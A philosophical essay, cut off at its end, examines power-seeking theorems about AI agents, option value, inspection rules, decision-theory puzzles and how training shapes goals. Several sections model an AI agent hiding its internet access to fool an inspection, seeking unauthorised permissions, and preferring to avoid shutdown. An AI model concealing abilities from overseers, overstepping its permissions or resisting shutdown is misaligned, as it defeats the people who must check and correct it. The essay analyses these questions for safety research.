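The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in a 1982 paper that more choice is not always better than less. In one of his cases, described in course notes from Pomona College, prenatal tests and legal abortion give parents a choice about having a child with Down's syndrome. Many people find this choice terrifying, whatever they decide, and others may hold them responsible for the result. Dworkin also rejected the reply that people can decline to use a liberty they don't want. Green (2012) explains in *Dworkin on choice* that everyone else gets the liberty too, and a person may object to that.

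David Velleman, building on Schelling and Dworkin, gives two examples in *Against the Right to Die* of how an option can harm the person who has it. A night cashier is better off unable to open the safe, because the ability would make him a target. If a robber does point a gun at him, opening the safe may be his best choice, but he would still rather not have had that option. A dinner invitation does a different kind of harm, because the guest can no longer be absent without refusing someone. He may then prefer attending to refusing, even though he would have preferred not to be invited.

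Velleman applies this to euthanasia. He assumes that patients never choose wrongly, so his argument doesn't rely on protecting them from their own mistakes. A patient whom the law allows to choose death can no longer stay alive by default, and may feel obliged to justify staying alive to relatives who bear the burden of her care. She might then rationally choose to die, although she would have been best off without the choice. Asking her first whether she wants the option doesn't help, because she may feel obliged to justify that answer too.

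Choice can be valuable in general despite these cases. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, counts Dworkin among his opponents and argues that even rich societies should keep expanding choice, partly because people's preferences change more than they expect. But he accepts that more choice is sometimes worse all things considered, and the cashier's case requires only that.

### A fixed rule that inspects the menu

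Most of these cases need a second person who changes plans after learning what the chooser can do. Robbers avoid the bank with the time lock, and the seller lowers her price. A lone agent can face the same situation if a fixed rule sets the agent's reward according to which options it has.

Some industrial presses run only while the operator holds down two buttons, one with each hand, and so cannot reach under the press. A fishing licence may forbid a boat to carry a fine-meshed net, whether or not the crew uses it. A database may release its records only to programs that have no internet access.

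Suppose an AI agent has internet access and would like to use such a database. There is a probability p = 0.1 that it will need the internet for its task, in which case access will be worth v = 50. The records are worth k = 10. Keeping its access is worth pv = 5 on average, and giving it up is worth 10. The agent should therefore give up an option of this kind if

k > pv

Internet access is strictly harmful here. Without a way to drop it, the agent would get 5 instead of 10, so it should be willing to give up as much as 5 to get rid of it.

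The agent has reason to keep its access until the inspection if it will learn something relevant in the meantime. Suppose it finds out just before the inspection whether it will need the internet. It then keeps its access in one case out of ten and takes the records in the other nine, for an average of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. Waiting has an option value of 4, so the agent should surrender its access early only if the delay itself would lose it more than that.

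The agent may also be able to regain access after it has the records. If regaining access costs 20, the agent will do it whenever it turns out to need the internet, and the whole plan is worth 10 + 0.1 × (50 − 20) = 13. A rule that requires only one inspection therefore rewards a temporary lack of options. The press avoids this problem by checking the buttons for as long as it runs.

### Seeming to lack an option

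The agent could also keep its internet access and hide it. Suppose the inspection detects a hidden option with probability d. An agent that the inspection catches gets no records and pays a fine of f, but keeps its access. Hiding is then worth

pv + (1 − d)k − df

Honest surrender is worth k, so it is better than hiding if

d(k + f) > pv

With the figures above and no fine, d must exceed 0.5. The table compares hiding the access with the 10 the agent gets by giving it up and the 5 it gets by keeping it openly.

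| Chance of detection | Value of hiding, no fine | Value of hiding, fine of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −10 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | −22.5 |
| 1 | 5 | −35 |

If an inspection catches a quarter of hidden options and there is no fine, the agent's best plan is to hide its options, because it is rewarded for seeming to lack them. The agent ends up with both the records and the internet, the combination the rule was meant to prevent. In one respect, having no rule would have been less dangerous, because without a reward for lacking access, the agent would have had no reason to conceal it.

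If the inspection also removes any hidden access it finds, the threshold without a fine falls from a half to a third. A fine also lowers the threshold, but the fine needed to keep the agent honest grows quickly as detection gets worse. It has to exceed pv/d − k, which is about 7 when d is 0.3 and 490 when d is 0.01. A more capable agent would presumably hide things better, so a fine that works for one agent may be too small for its successor.

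Large fines cause trouble if the inspection makes mistakes in the other direction. Let e be the probability that it wrongly accuses an agent that has really given up its access. Surrender is then better than hiding only if

(d − e)(k + f) > pv

With no fine and e = 0.2, d has to exceed 0.7. A fine of 40 would lower that threshold to 0.3, but honest surrender would then be worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. The agent would do better to keep its access openly, provided the rule doesn't fine agents for that. So a heavy fine combined with frequent false alarms can stop concealment without leading any agent to give up an option.

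Schelling advised the house buyer to make his claim true, because a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. That works for a bet, which the buyer can show to the seller. It is harder to prove that an option is absent. An agent can hand over a password, but it can't easily show that it has no copy and no other way in. An inspector can remove this difficulty only for the routes it controls, for instance by running the agent on a machine with no network connection.

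Inspectors also have to choose a condition they can observe. Schelling noted that a threat may have to penalise carrying weapons instead of using them, because it must attach to visible acts. The fishing licence treats nets the same way. But an agent can then meet the visible condition while keeping the ability it was supposed to rule out. For example, an operator can tape down one of the press's two buttons and run it with one hand free.

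### Rewards for what an agent would do

Some rules depend on a prediction of the agent's later choice. In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives before the time for drinking, and the winner is free to pour the toxin away. This freedom makes the prize hard to win, because a rational agent knows it will have no reason to drink once the money has arrived, and so seems unable to sincerely intend to drink.

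Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, analyses a version with an imperfect lie detector. He treats the illness as equivalent to losing $100,000 and assumes that the detector recognises 90 percent of true statements and 80 percent of lies. Someone who intends to drink the toxin, says so and then drinks it can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $800,000. Someone who lies about intending to drink it can expect only $200,000. Wapner concludes that the better plan is unavailable to a rational person, who can only lie and hope to go undetected. On these figures, being free to pour the toxin away costs such a person $600,000.

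Some philosophers think that a rational person can form the intention after all. On their view, drinking is rational because it was rational to intend to drink. Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that both main versions of this view fail, including the one that treats the intention as a promise to oneself. Semerani (2025) discusses another explanation of why people can't form the intention in *Intentions, action, and reasons*. The money is a reason for being in a certain mental state, and such reasons may not count as reasons for intending anything.

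Two related puzzles don't depend on what an intention is. Derek Parfit described the first in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. She can't enforce payment, but she is very good at telling whether people mean what they say. Suppose rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller and the driver wants $1,000.

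The second is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. One box holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

A causal agent picks the act with the best effects, while an evidential agent picks the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented in 2017, treats a decision as the output of a procedure that a predictor may also have modelled. A functional agent chooses the output that leads to the best results, including its effect on the predictor's model. The table assumes that predictors are perfect and that the agent in the toxin puzzle can check its bank balance before it drinks.

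| Puzzle | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Functional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | Wouldn't drink, gets $0 | Wouldn't drink, gets $0 | Drinks, gets $900,000 |
| Hitchhiker | Wouldn't pay, stays in the desert | Wouldn't pay, stays in the desert | Pays, gets $999,000 |
| Transparent boxes | Takes what it sees, gets $1,000 | Takes what it sees, gets $1,000 | Leaves the $1,000, gets $1,000,000 |

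The causal and evidential agents agree because each already knows whether it has the money or the ride, so its act can't change that fact or provide new evidence about it. If the evidential agent in the toxin puzzle hadn't checked its balance, drinking would be evidence that it had the money, and it would drink. The functional agent's result in the first row assumes that the billionaire's test predicts what the agent will do. If the test only detected a mental state that the agent could drop afterwards, the functional agent would also prefer to take the money and not drink the toxin.

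Defenders of causal decision theory reply that these puzzles reward people for being disposed to act irrationally. Once the traveller is in town, paying only loses him $1,000. Defenders of functional decision theory answer that their agent is the one that gets to town. The two sides disagree about which act is rational at the end, but the disagreement largely disappears if the agent can bind itself in advance.

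### Binding oneself before the prediction

Suppose the traveller can switch on a device before the driver stops that will automatically transfer $1,000 to her on arrival. The driver can tell with certainty whether the device is on, but without it she reads people correctly only 80 percent of the time.

| Traveller | Expected value without the device | With the device |
|---|---|---|
| Causal or evidential | $200,000 | $999,000 |
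| Functional | $799,200 | $999,000 |

All three theories recommend switching the device on. The causal agent does so because the device will cause the driver to help, and the evidential agent does so because switching it on is evidence that it will be rescued. The functional agent would have paid anyway, but the device stops the driver from mistaking it for an agent that won't pay. If the driver never made that mistake, the functional agent would gain nothing from the device.

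Once the predictor has filled the boxes, a causal agent has no reason to bind itself, because binding can't change their contents. An evidential agent that hasn't seen inside the boxes would still bind itself, since binding would be evidence that the large box is full. After seeing both boxes full, neither agent has a reason to bind itself.

This remedy has limited use in the toxin puzzle, because the billionaire pays only for an intention to drink voluntarily. A pump that forced the toxin down the agent's throat would not qualify. The agent would have to change its own decision procedure so that it drinks willingly, which is much easier to imagine for a program than for a person.

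The traveller would do best if he only appeared to lack the option of refusing to pay, so that the driver wrongly expected payment. Ignoring false alarms, a bluff is worth $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance that it works, while an honest commitment is worth $999,000. Bluffing is therefore worse if the driver catches more than one bluff in a thousand. This threshold is far lower than in the database example because the traveller risks $1,000,000 to keep $1,000. Predictors don't need to be nearly perfect for honesty to be the better choice, as long as the reward for it is large compared with the value of the option.

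A driver who guesses people's motives may not count as part of a fixed environment. But a rescue drone could follow the same rule mechanically, picking up only travellers its software predicts will pay. An agent facing the drone is a lone agent, and being free not to pay harms the agent as much as it would with the driver.

### What the theorem says about such environments

Turner and colleagues proved that when one of two branches contains a copy of the other plus additional options, most goals favour the larger branch. Whether a rule that rewards missing options contradicts this theorem depends on what the agent receives.

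If the agent is rewarded simply for being in a state without the option, that reward is part of its goal. Reassigning rewards among states can give the same reward to a state in which the agent still has the option, so the original goal is one of the exceptions the theorem already allows.

If giving up an option gives the agent access to something else, the theorem may itself imply that giving it up is best for most goals. Suppose an agent with a cutting torch stands at a gate that opens only for agents without one. If it keeps the torch, it can settle in either of two rooms. If it drops the torch, it can pass through the gate and settle in any of three others, but it can never return. The rooms' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, dropping the torch is best for three goals in five. POWER at a discount factor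 of 1 is 3/4 after dropping the torch and 2/3 after keeping it.

Gallow finds that agents with random desires lean towards acts that leave them more choices later, but he warns that this differs from a bias towards acquiring resources or power in the ordinary sense. The gate shows the difference, because the agent there gains options by losing a tool. Gallow rejects the reply that power is always useful if we count only abilities that have no drawbacks for the agent, which would exclude the torch. He objects that this makes the claim true by definition, and equally true of birthday candles that have no drawbacks.

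The theorem applies to the gate only if the state includes what the agent is carrying. If the state recorded only the agent's position, the same act in the same state would sometimes open the gate and sometimes not, so the model would no longer be a Markov decision process with fixed rules. Adding the agent's available options to the state fixes this but multiplies the number of states. If a rule depends on ten permissions, each of which the agent may have or lack, every position becomes 1,024 states. The exact copies that the theorem requires may also be harder to find, because the rule treats otherwise similar states differently.

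So inspection doesn't refute the theorem, but it does defeat the simpler argument that a free extra option can't lower the best result an agent can get. That argument assumes nothing else changes when the option is added. An agent would lose nothing if it could choose whether to have the torch, but an agent that can't get rid of its torch can't get through the gate.

The theorem is harder to apply when the drone predicts what the traveller would do in town. Two travellers in the same place with the same possessions can differ in what they would do there, so the drone's rule doesn't fit a Markov decision process, even when the state lists every option. A modeller could add the agent's program to the state and treat rewriting the program as an act. Installing a program that pays would then be an ordinary move towards the states that follow rescue. But the installed program would determine what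 the agent does in town, whereas the theorem assumes that the agent is free to choose the best act in every state. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the desert case unless the drone's prediction depends only on things like the payment device, which the state can record.

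## How large a share of possible goals these are

Sharadin notes that a single exception doesn't refute a thesis about a wide range of goals. Exceptions would matter more if they made up a large share of all possible goals. Counting can't settle whether they do, because, as Gallow showed, infinitely many goals can favour each side of a choice. Defining a share requires a measure, a rule for how much weight different goals receive.

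### Counting the ends of a fork

Suppose an agent can go left, to a single end state, or right, where it can pick any one of three. If the utilities of the four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is best for a quarter of goals, so going right is better for three quarters of them.

Suppose the room on the left has a lamp with five brightness settings, and the agent can choose which one to keep permanently. If we describe each setting as a separate state, there are eight end states, and only three are on the right. The share of goals that favour going right falls to 3/8, although the building is the same as before.

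If chance picks the setting, splitting the room has the opposite effect. Going left is then worth the average of five draws, which is rarely very high. If utilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, going right is better for 85 percent of goals.

The right description depends on whether the agent's goal is likely to distinguish between brightness settings. Suppose a fraction q of goals give the five settings independent utilities, and the rest treat them all alike. If the agent controls the lamp, going right is better for 3/4 − 3q/8 of goals, which is more than half only if q is below 2/3. A modeller who lists the states therefore makes an assumption about goals, and so do Turner and colleagues, because they reassign rewards among whatever states the model contains.

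### Goals about whole histories

The same problem arises for goals about whole histories. Suppose an agent presses a button ten times, choosing A or B each time. If it presses A first, the screen goes blank for good, but if it presses B first, the screen displays each of the nine later presses. The table gives each distinguishable result an independent random utility.

| What the goal can distinguish | Results after A | Results after B | Share of goals favouring B |
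|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Everything the screen showed | 1 | 512 | 99.8% |
| Everything it showed and every press | 512 | 512 | 50% |

In the last row, the agent can still press the buttons in 512 different sequences after the screen goes blank. The presses do nothing, but each sequence counts as a different history with its own score. Swapping the scores of the histories that start with A and those that start with B turns any goal that favours B into one that favours A, so neither first press has an advantage.

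This tie would disappear if pressing A switched off the agent itself. The agent would make no further presses, so only one history would follow A, and B would again be better for 99.8 percent of goals. Even with the tie, options still matter to an agent with such a goal. It wants one exact sequence of ten presses, so it has a strong reason to keep both buttons working until it has finished.

Most of these random goals would look senseless to an observer. One might assign a score of 0.93 to one sequence and 0.02 to another that differs by a single press. The 50 percent figure is correct for such goals, but it is relevant to real agents only if their goals resemble these.

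### Desires drawn at random

Gallow uses a similar model to test Bostrom's list. A *world* in this model is a complete way for history to go, and Sia's desires assign each world a number, D(W). She rates an act A by its expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

P_A(W) is the probability Sia gives to world W on the supposition that she performs A. Gallow draws the numbers D(W) independently, with the same average for every world and a distribution symmetric around that average, and asks which act Sia would choose. He assumes that worlds include her choice of act, so two different acts never lead to the same world.

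Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision. With three or more acts, some can still be likelier than others to come first. If the desires follow the same normal distribution for every world, with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The standard deviation of an act's expected value across desires is σ if the act has a certain result and σ/2 if it spreads its probability evenly over four worlds. Suppose Sia has one certain act and two uncertain ones. The certain act is best for about 40 percent of desires and worst for about 40 percent, because its value is more often extreme in both directions. Each uncertain act is best for about 30 percent.

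This is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, but its size is limited. Gallow proves that in a decision with n acts, each act has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25 percent for three acts. No act can have more than a 50 percent chance, because it must be better than every alternative to be chosen, and it is better than any given alternative only half the time.

Gallow's other two biases appear when Sia makes several choices in a row. One is towards keeping her desires, which she does with two thirds of possible goals in the two-prize case. The other is towards acts that leave her more choices later. If ten prizes are offered one per day, starting today, Sia passes up the first with nine tenths of possible goals, because the best prize is probably a later one.

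More choices later can also mean more uncertainty, and the biases then favor different options. Suppose a quiet life offers two plans, each with a certain result, and an ambitious life offers three plans. If the ambitious plans also had certain results, the ambitious life would be better for 60 percent of normally distributed desires. If each ambitious plan instead spreads its probability evenly over four possible results that no other plan shares, the figure drops to about 44 percent, so the quiet life is better for most desires.

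In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow applied this to seeking power. An early step that opens up more choices leads to more plans, which makes the step more likely, but those plans are less predictable, which makes it less likely. He had no idea which effect would be larger in the case a commenter raised.

### Why survival and resources drop out

None of these biases favours survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can stop and stay alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With at most two rounds, she has three plans: stop at once, play once or play twice. Playing is the better first move for about 64 percent of normally distributed desires. The figure would be 67 percent if all three plans had certain results. Allowing more rounds can only raise the figure, because it adds ways to play without adding ways to stop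 at once.

Gallow's method gives survival no special status. A world in which Sia dies in the first round is just another world that she may or may not like. He also sees no reason to think that gathering resources or improving technology generally leaves less to chance. Sia may leave more to chance by making herself more intelligent, since she can't predict what she will choose afterwards.

A commenter on the draft objected that comparing particular plans misses the point, because even if any two plans are equally likely to be preferred, nearly all the best plans may begin with "improve technology". Whether they do depends on how the goals are sampled.

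Suppose an agent has ten steps to set a dial that starts at 0. On each step it can move the dial by one in either direction or leave it alone. Or it can use the first step to fit a stronger motor, after which each move shifts the dial by exactly ten. The agent can reach 21 positions without the motor (every whole number from −10 to 10) and 19 with it (every multiple of ten from −90 to 90).

| How the goals are drawn | Motor better | Motor worse | Tie |
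|---|---|---|---|
| An independent utility for each position | 43% | 49% | 8% |
| Get close to a random target from −90 to 90 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| Get close to a random target from −20 to 20 | 25% | 45% | 30% |

If utilities are independent, the motor gives no advantage, because it doesn't increase the number of positions. The motor is useful for most goals in the second row because neighbouring positions have similar values and most targets are far away. Another commenter pointed out more generally that similar worlds should have similar values, which violates Gallow's assumption of independence. That assumption is the most serious weakness of his model, because few goals that anyone can describe would treat one world as excellent and an almost identical one as terrible.

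Gallow also doesn't put a probability distribution on the decisions Sia might face, because he knows of no natural one. He shows that for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which Sia is no more likely to pursue that item than not. These items could still be common means in most of the decisions that real agents face.

### What counts as more power

Tarsney avoids many of these assumptions by asking which results hold for every reasonable way of drawing utilities. He requires only that the distribution treat all outcomes alike, rule out no region of possible utilities, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He gives four definitions of power, each based on the gambles an agent can choose from, where a gamble assigns each outcome a probability. These definitions support conclusions of different strength.

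| Definition | When one branch has more power than another | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the same gambles and at least one more | More likely to be the larger branch |
| Interiority | It extends the other's gambles in every direction | The larger branch with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to be the larger branch |
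| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to be the larger branch |

Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely meet the two conditions, inclusion and interiority. Relabelling makes them easier to meet, because the branches no longer need to lead to the same places. The fork meets permuted inclusion, since swapping the left-hand end state with one of the three on the right puts it among those three.

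Permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee any advantage, however. Suppose one branch gives a red prize with probability 1/2, a blue one with 1/3 and a green one with 1/6. The other branch offers a choice of two gambles. One gives red, blue and green with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping red and blue in the first branch's gamble produces one of these two, so the second branch has more power under this definition. But an agent takes the first branch if it prefers red to blue and the second if it prefers blue to red, and these preferences are equally likely.

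Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible situations can work this way. Suppose there are ten outcomes. A *veto* lets the agent remove one, after which the other nine are equally likely. A *boost* raises one outcome's probability to 1/4 and gives each of the others a probability of 1/12.

| Agent | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.92 |
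| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A random agent will probably take the veto if nearly all agents are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Both populations treat the ten outcomes alike, so Tarsney's conditions don't distinguish them, and neither the veto nor the boost can count as more power for agents in general. Predicting the choice requires knowing more about how agents get their goals.

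The uncertainty shrinks as power becomes nearly absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with probability 0.99 would expect at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, however hard it was to please. Suppose that an agent which tries to gain such power and fails gets 0. If it expects 0.5 from leaving things alone, it should try if its chance of success is above about 51 percent. If it expects 0.95, it should try only if the chance is above about 96 percent.

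Tarsney mentions both exceptions that these figures suggest, saying that near-absolute power tempts most agents unless they already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. He adds that his results may have little bearing on agents in a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the counting method to argue against its users. In the eight-state map, an agent chooses between shutdown, a left-hand side and a right-hand side. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. Each of these states is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland.

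A large enough Dreamland contains a copy of each of the other two sides, so it beats both for most goals by the theorem. With 96 states in Dreamland and independent random rewards, entering it is best for at least 96 percent of goals that depend only on the long-run average reward.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily make agents harmless by building a Dreamland and telling them about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and would value the whole network about as much as a single shutdown state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but it means that the number of states doesn't determine what agents do, which undermines the argument that they avoid shutdown because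 it is only one state.

The second reply seems better than Thorstad allows. A defender can say that goals usually distinguish between a forest and a city but rarely between two imaginary sheep. The outside world would then offer more options that matter to the agent, even if Dreamland offers more options in total. But this is a claim about what agents are likely to care about, so the defender has to support it with evidence about goals.

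Thorstad's other objection is that facts about reassigned goals are little help in predicting how a given agent will behave. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and the other seven states at 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, arranged so that it prefers to shut down. If the agent counts only its long-run average reward, shutdown is the single best choice in about 19 percent of the ways to rearrange these numbers. Thorstad argues that this would make the agent's preference for shutdown lucky only if the agent could easily have had the rearranged values instead.

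He compares this to meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. Suppose he values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange these values among the four acts make some crime the best choice. Adding more crimes to the list would increase that fraction without making him any more likely to have become a criminal.

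This objection is decisive against using the theorems to predict the behaviour of an agent whose goal is already known. The theorems are more useful when the goal is unknown and the rearrangements represent an observer's ignorance. Even then, the observer usually knows something about where the agent came from, which can justify giving some arrangements far more weight than others. The process that produces goals would determine those weights directly, but the results above don't model it.

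### Natural descriptions and simple goals

Defenders of the counting argument can argue that the agent's sensors make some descriptions of the states better than others. If its camera can't detect the lamp's brightness, no goal about what it sees can depend on the brightness setting. On this view, the five-way split is an error that anyone can correct by checking the agent's sensors.

This reply rules out some artificial descriptions, but sensors can also distinguish too many things. A better camera might let the agent tell a thousand settings apart without making it care about any of them. The count would change with each new camera, even if the goal stayed the same.

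A more promising reply is to give simple goals extra weight. One standard way is to halve a goal's weight for each additional bit in its shortest description. A goal that takes 20 bits to describe then has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 30. This favours goals such as "keep the screen lit" over a table of unrelated scores for 1,024 sequences of presses, and so gives little weight to most of the senseless goals behind the 50 percent figure.

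But weighting goals by simplicity doesn't restore the original majority. Suppose a goal that favours shutdown takes 100 bits to describe, and 1,024 different swaps each turn it into a goal that favours staying on. Describing a new goal as the old one plus a swap takes ten more bits, to specify which swap to use. That gives each new goal 1/1,024 of the old one's weight, so together they weigh about as much as the old one. Some of the new goals may have shorter descriptions, but the swaps alone no longer prove that goals favouring staying on outweigh the rest.

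The result also depends on the language used to describe the goals, since that determines the length of each description. "Be switched off" is short in English, as are many goals that need centuries of work. A language that described "be switched off" in ten fewer bits would multiply that goal's weight by 1,024. Weighting goals by simplicity makes the measure more realistic, because goals that people can state are usually simple, but it doesn't give a definite share.

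Some people who worry about AI think the exact share is unimportant. Tarsney writes that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power "would be more than enough to worry about". On this view, the worry would remain even if a large minority of goals were exceptions. If 60 percent of goals give an agent no reason to seek power, and someone builds ten agents with independently drawn goals, the chance that none of them has a reason to seek power is only about 0.6 percent. Similar designs would make the agents' goals less independent and raise that chance, up to 60 percent if all ten shared one goal.

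The reply is partly sound, since a small probability of a very large loss can justify a great deal of caution. But it requires some estimate of that probability, and showing a bias towards open options falls far short of providing one. Thorstad distinguishes pursuing some power from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he thinks that only the second would support the argument for catastrophe. Very few of the people who want a monthly salary also want to rule the world. Anyone arguing from high stakes therefore has to estimate how many goals would justify seeking that much power, once the agent had taken the drawbacks and risks into account.

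### Where the exceptions fall

The measures give very different weights to the exceptions. In this table, the first two measures draw independent utilities from a continuous distribution.

| Kind of goal | Random utilities for end states | Random utilities for whole histories | Weight by simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the present act | None, unless states record acts | Practically none | Substantial ("press A now") |
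| Bounded, with many results equally good | Practically none | Practically none | Substantial ("make ten paperclips") |
| Favours one particular irreversible step | 1/4 for going left at the fork | 1/2 for a blank screen | Depends on the step; substantial for "be off" |
| Prizes having few options | None, unless states record the menu | As common as the opposite, if histories record the menu | Perhaps as common as the opposite |

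Act-based and bounded goals almost never arise from random draws because they require exact ties. A goal about only the first press must give the same score to all 512 histories that begin with A, and independent continuous draws have zero probability of producing that. Concluding that such goals are rare therefore only restates the assumption that each history gets its own separate value.

The shares change if ties are allowed. Suppose each end state at the fork is either good enough or not, with equal probability. Going right is then strictly better for 44 percent of goals, going left is strictly better for 6 percent, and the two are equally good for the remaining half. Right is usually better when the two differ, but for most goals its extra options add nothing to what the left already offers.

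The figures for an irreversible step include every goal for which the destination is the best outcome, whether or not its permanence matters. Among goals for which having few options is better, Tarsney considers an aversion to seeking power. He thinks someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should regard this aversion as just as likely as an attraction to power. The two then cancel out when we compare how many agents seek power, but the agents with the aversion are still exceptions.

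The table can't cover short horizons, because the theorems fix the discount factor, γ, before drawing the rewards. Estimating how common impatient goals are requires drawing γ too, and the answer can vary widely between ways of drawing it that both sound neutral. For example, the earlier investment that took ten steps and raised the reward from 1/2 to 3/4 was worthwhile only for a γ above 0.960. If γ is uniform between 0 and 1, about 96 percent of agents are too impatient for it. If the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is uniform between 1 and 1,000 steps, only about 2 percent are.

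An agent with any ordinary goal can have reason to avoid keeping options open. It may distrust its later choices because it discounts hyperbolically, or its environment may reward lacking an option, as when a gate closes to anyone carrying a torch. These reasons come from how the agent chooses and from its surroundings, not from its goal, so a distribution over goals can't be used to estimate how often they arise.

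## What training pushes a system's goals towards

How common the exceptions are among real systems depends on how those systems get their goals. Companies make current language-model agents in roughly three stages, which can overlap. They train a network to predict text, train it further on examples of how they want it to behave, and reward it for completing tasks. Each stage adjusts the network's parameters to improve its score rather than specifying a goal directly, so the system ends up with whatever goals happened to produce good scores.

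### Predicting the next token

In the first stage, the network reads existing text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It scores well if it gave a high probability to the token that follows. The text is fixed, so the network can't improve its later scores by steering the text towards something easy to predict. This stage therefore doesn't reward influence over the future.

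The network may still look ahead. It can use what it computes at one token when it predicts later ones, so training also improves early computations that help only with later predictions. Language models trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note in *MONA* (2025), although nobody set out to make them plan.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives more direct evidence of planning. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet and found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before it started the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through the later stages of training, so the experiment doesn't show that prediction alone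 leads to planning.

Planning a couplet requires the ability to look ahead, but not a goal about the distant future. The training text describes people with many kinds of goals, from gamblers to founders of dynasties, and a network has to model all of them to predict what they write. Later training strongly influences which of these goals the system acts on.

### Reward until the episode ends

In reinforcement learning, developers let the agent attempt a task and make the behaviour that earned reward more likely. An ordinary algorithm credits each act with the discounted total of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. Rewards after the episode don't count, so the agent faces a deadline. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests at the end, and there is a 10 percent chance that a crash will destroy its work. A backup that reduces this risk to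 1 percent raises the expected reward by 0.09, but stealing a password that would only help with tomorrow's task adds nothing.

But the reward for stealing the password is zero, not negative. If the theft takes no time and nobody notices it, an agent that steals the password scores the same as one that doesn't. Training then gives the agent no reason to steal, but it doesn't remove the habit if the agent already has it.

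### Written guidance about power

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it to produce and rank training examples. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways, to refuse power it shouldn't be granted, and to cooperate with people who oversee or revoke its power. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct it or shut it down, so it intends corrigibility to be part of Claude's character.

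This differs from the hermit's goal of having few options, because Claude may accept and use authorised power. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions are closer to act-based rules, because they restrict what Claude itself does and don't require it to minimise violations in the world. Claude should follow them even if it expects this to lead to retraining that makes it break one later.

The constitution describes the goals Anthropic wants its models to have, but the company acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect and may not produce them. Other stages of training may also work against the constitution. Suppose acquiring unauthorised permissions raises an agent's success rate from 80 to 85 percent, and the grader checks only the finished work. Unless the developers also penalise this behaviour, reinforcement learning will then favour it, even though the constitution forbids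 it.

### When a limit never affects training

A bound on the reward doesn't guarantee a bound on the learned goal. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it packs, up to ten, but episodes are so short that it never packs more than eight. "Pack up to ten boxes" and "pack as many boxes as possible" lead to the same behavior in every episode, so the cap has no effect on what the agent learns. If the agent has the second goal and is later given a whole day, it will keep packing after the tenth box and may try to get more boxes.

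Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, despite correct feedback in training. In the best-known example, an agent learned to play the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Thorstad cites two other cases. An agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys in a place full of them and ignored the chests. Another learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then deforested new environments. Both agents gathered far more than their designers wanted because scarcity or depletion hadn't mattered enough in training.

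Reward is a training signal, and an agent need not adopt it as a goal. Turner and Tadepalli point out that reward changes how a network generalises but doesn't ensure that the network will optimise reward in unfamiliar situations.

Thorstad replies that broader training makes such errors rarer, and that the examples come from very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models understand what people mean by an instruction, but weaker evidence about their goals, because a system can describe a limit correctly without having learned to stay within it.

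### Goals that reach past the episode

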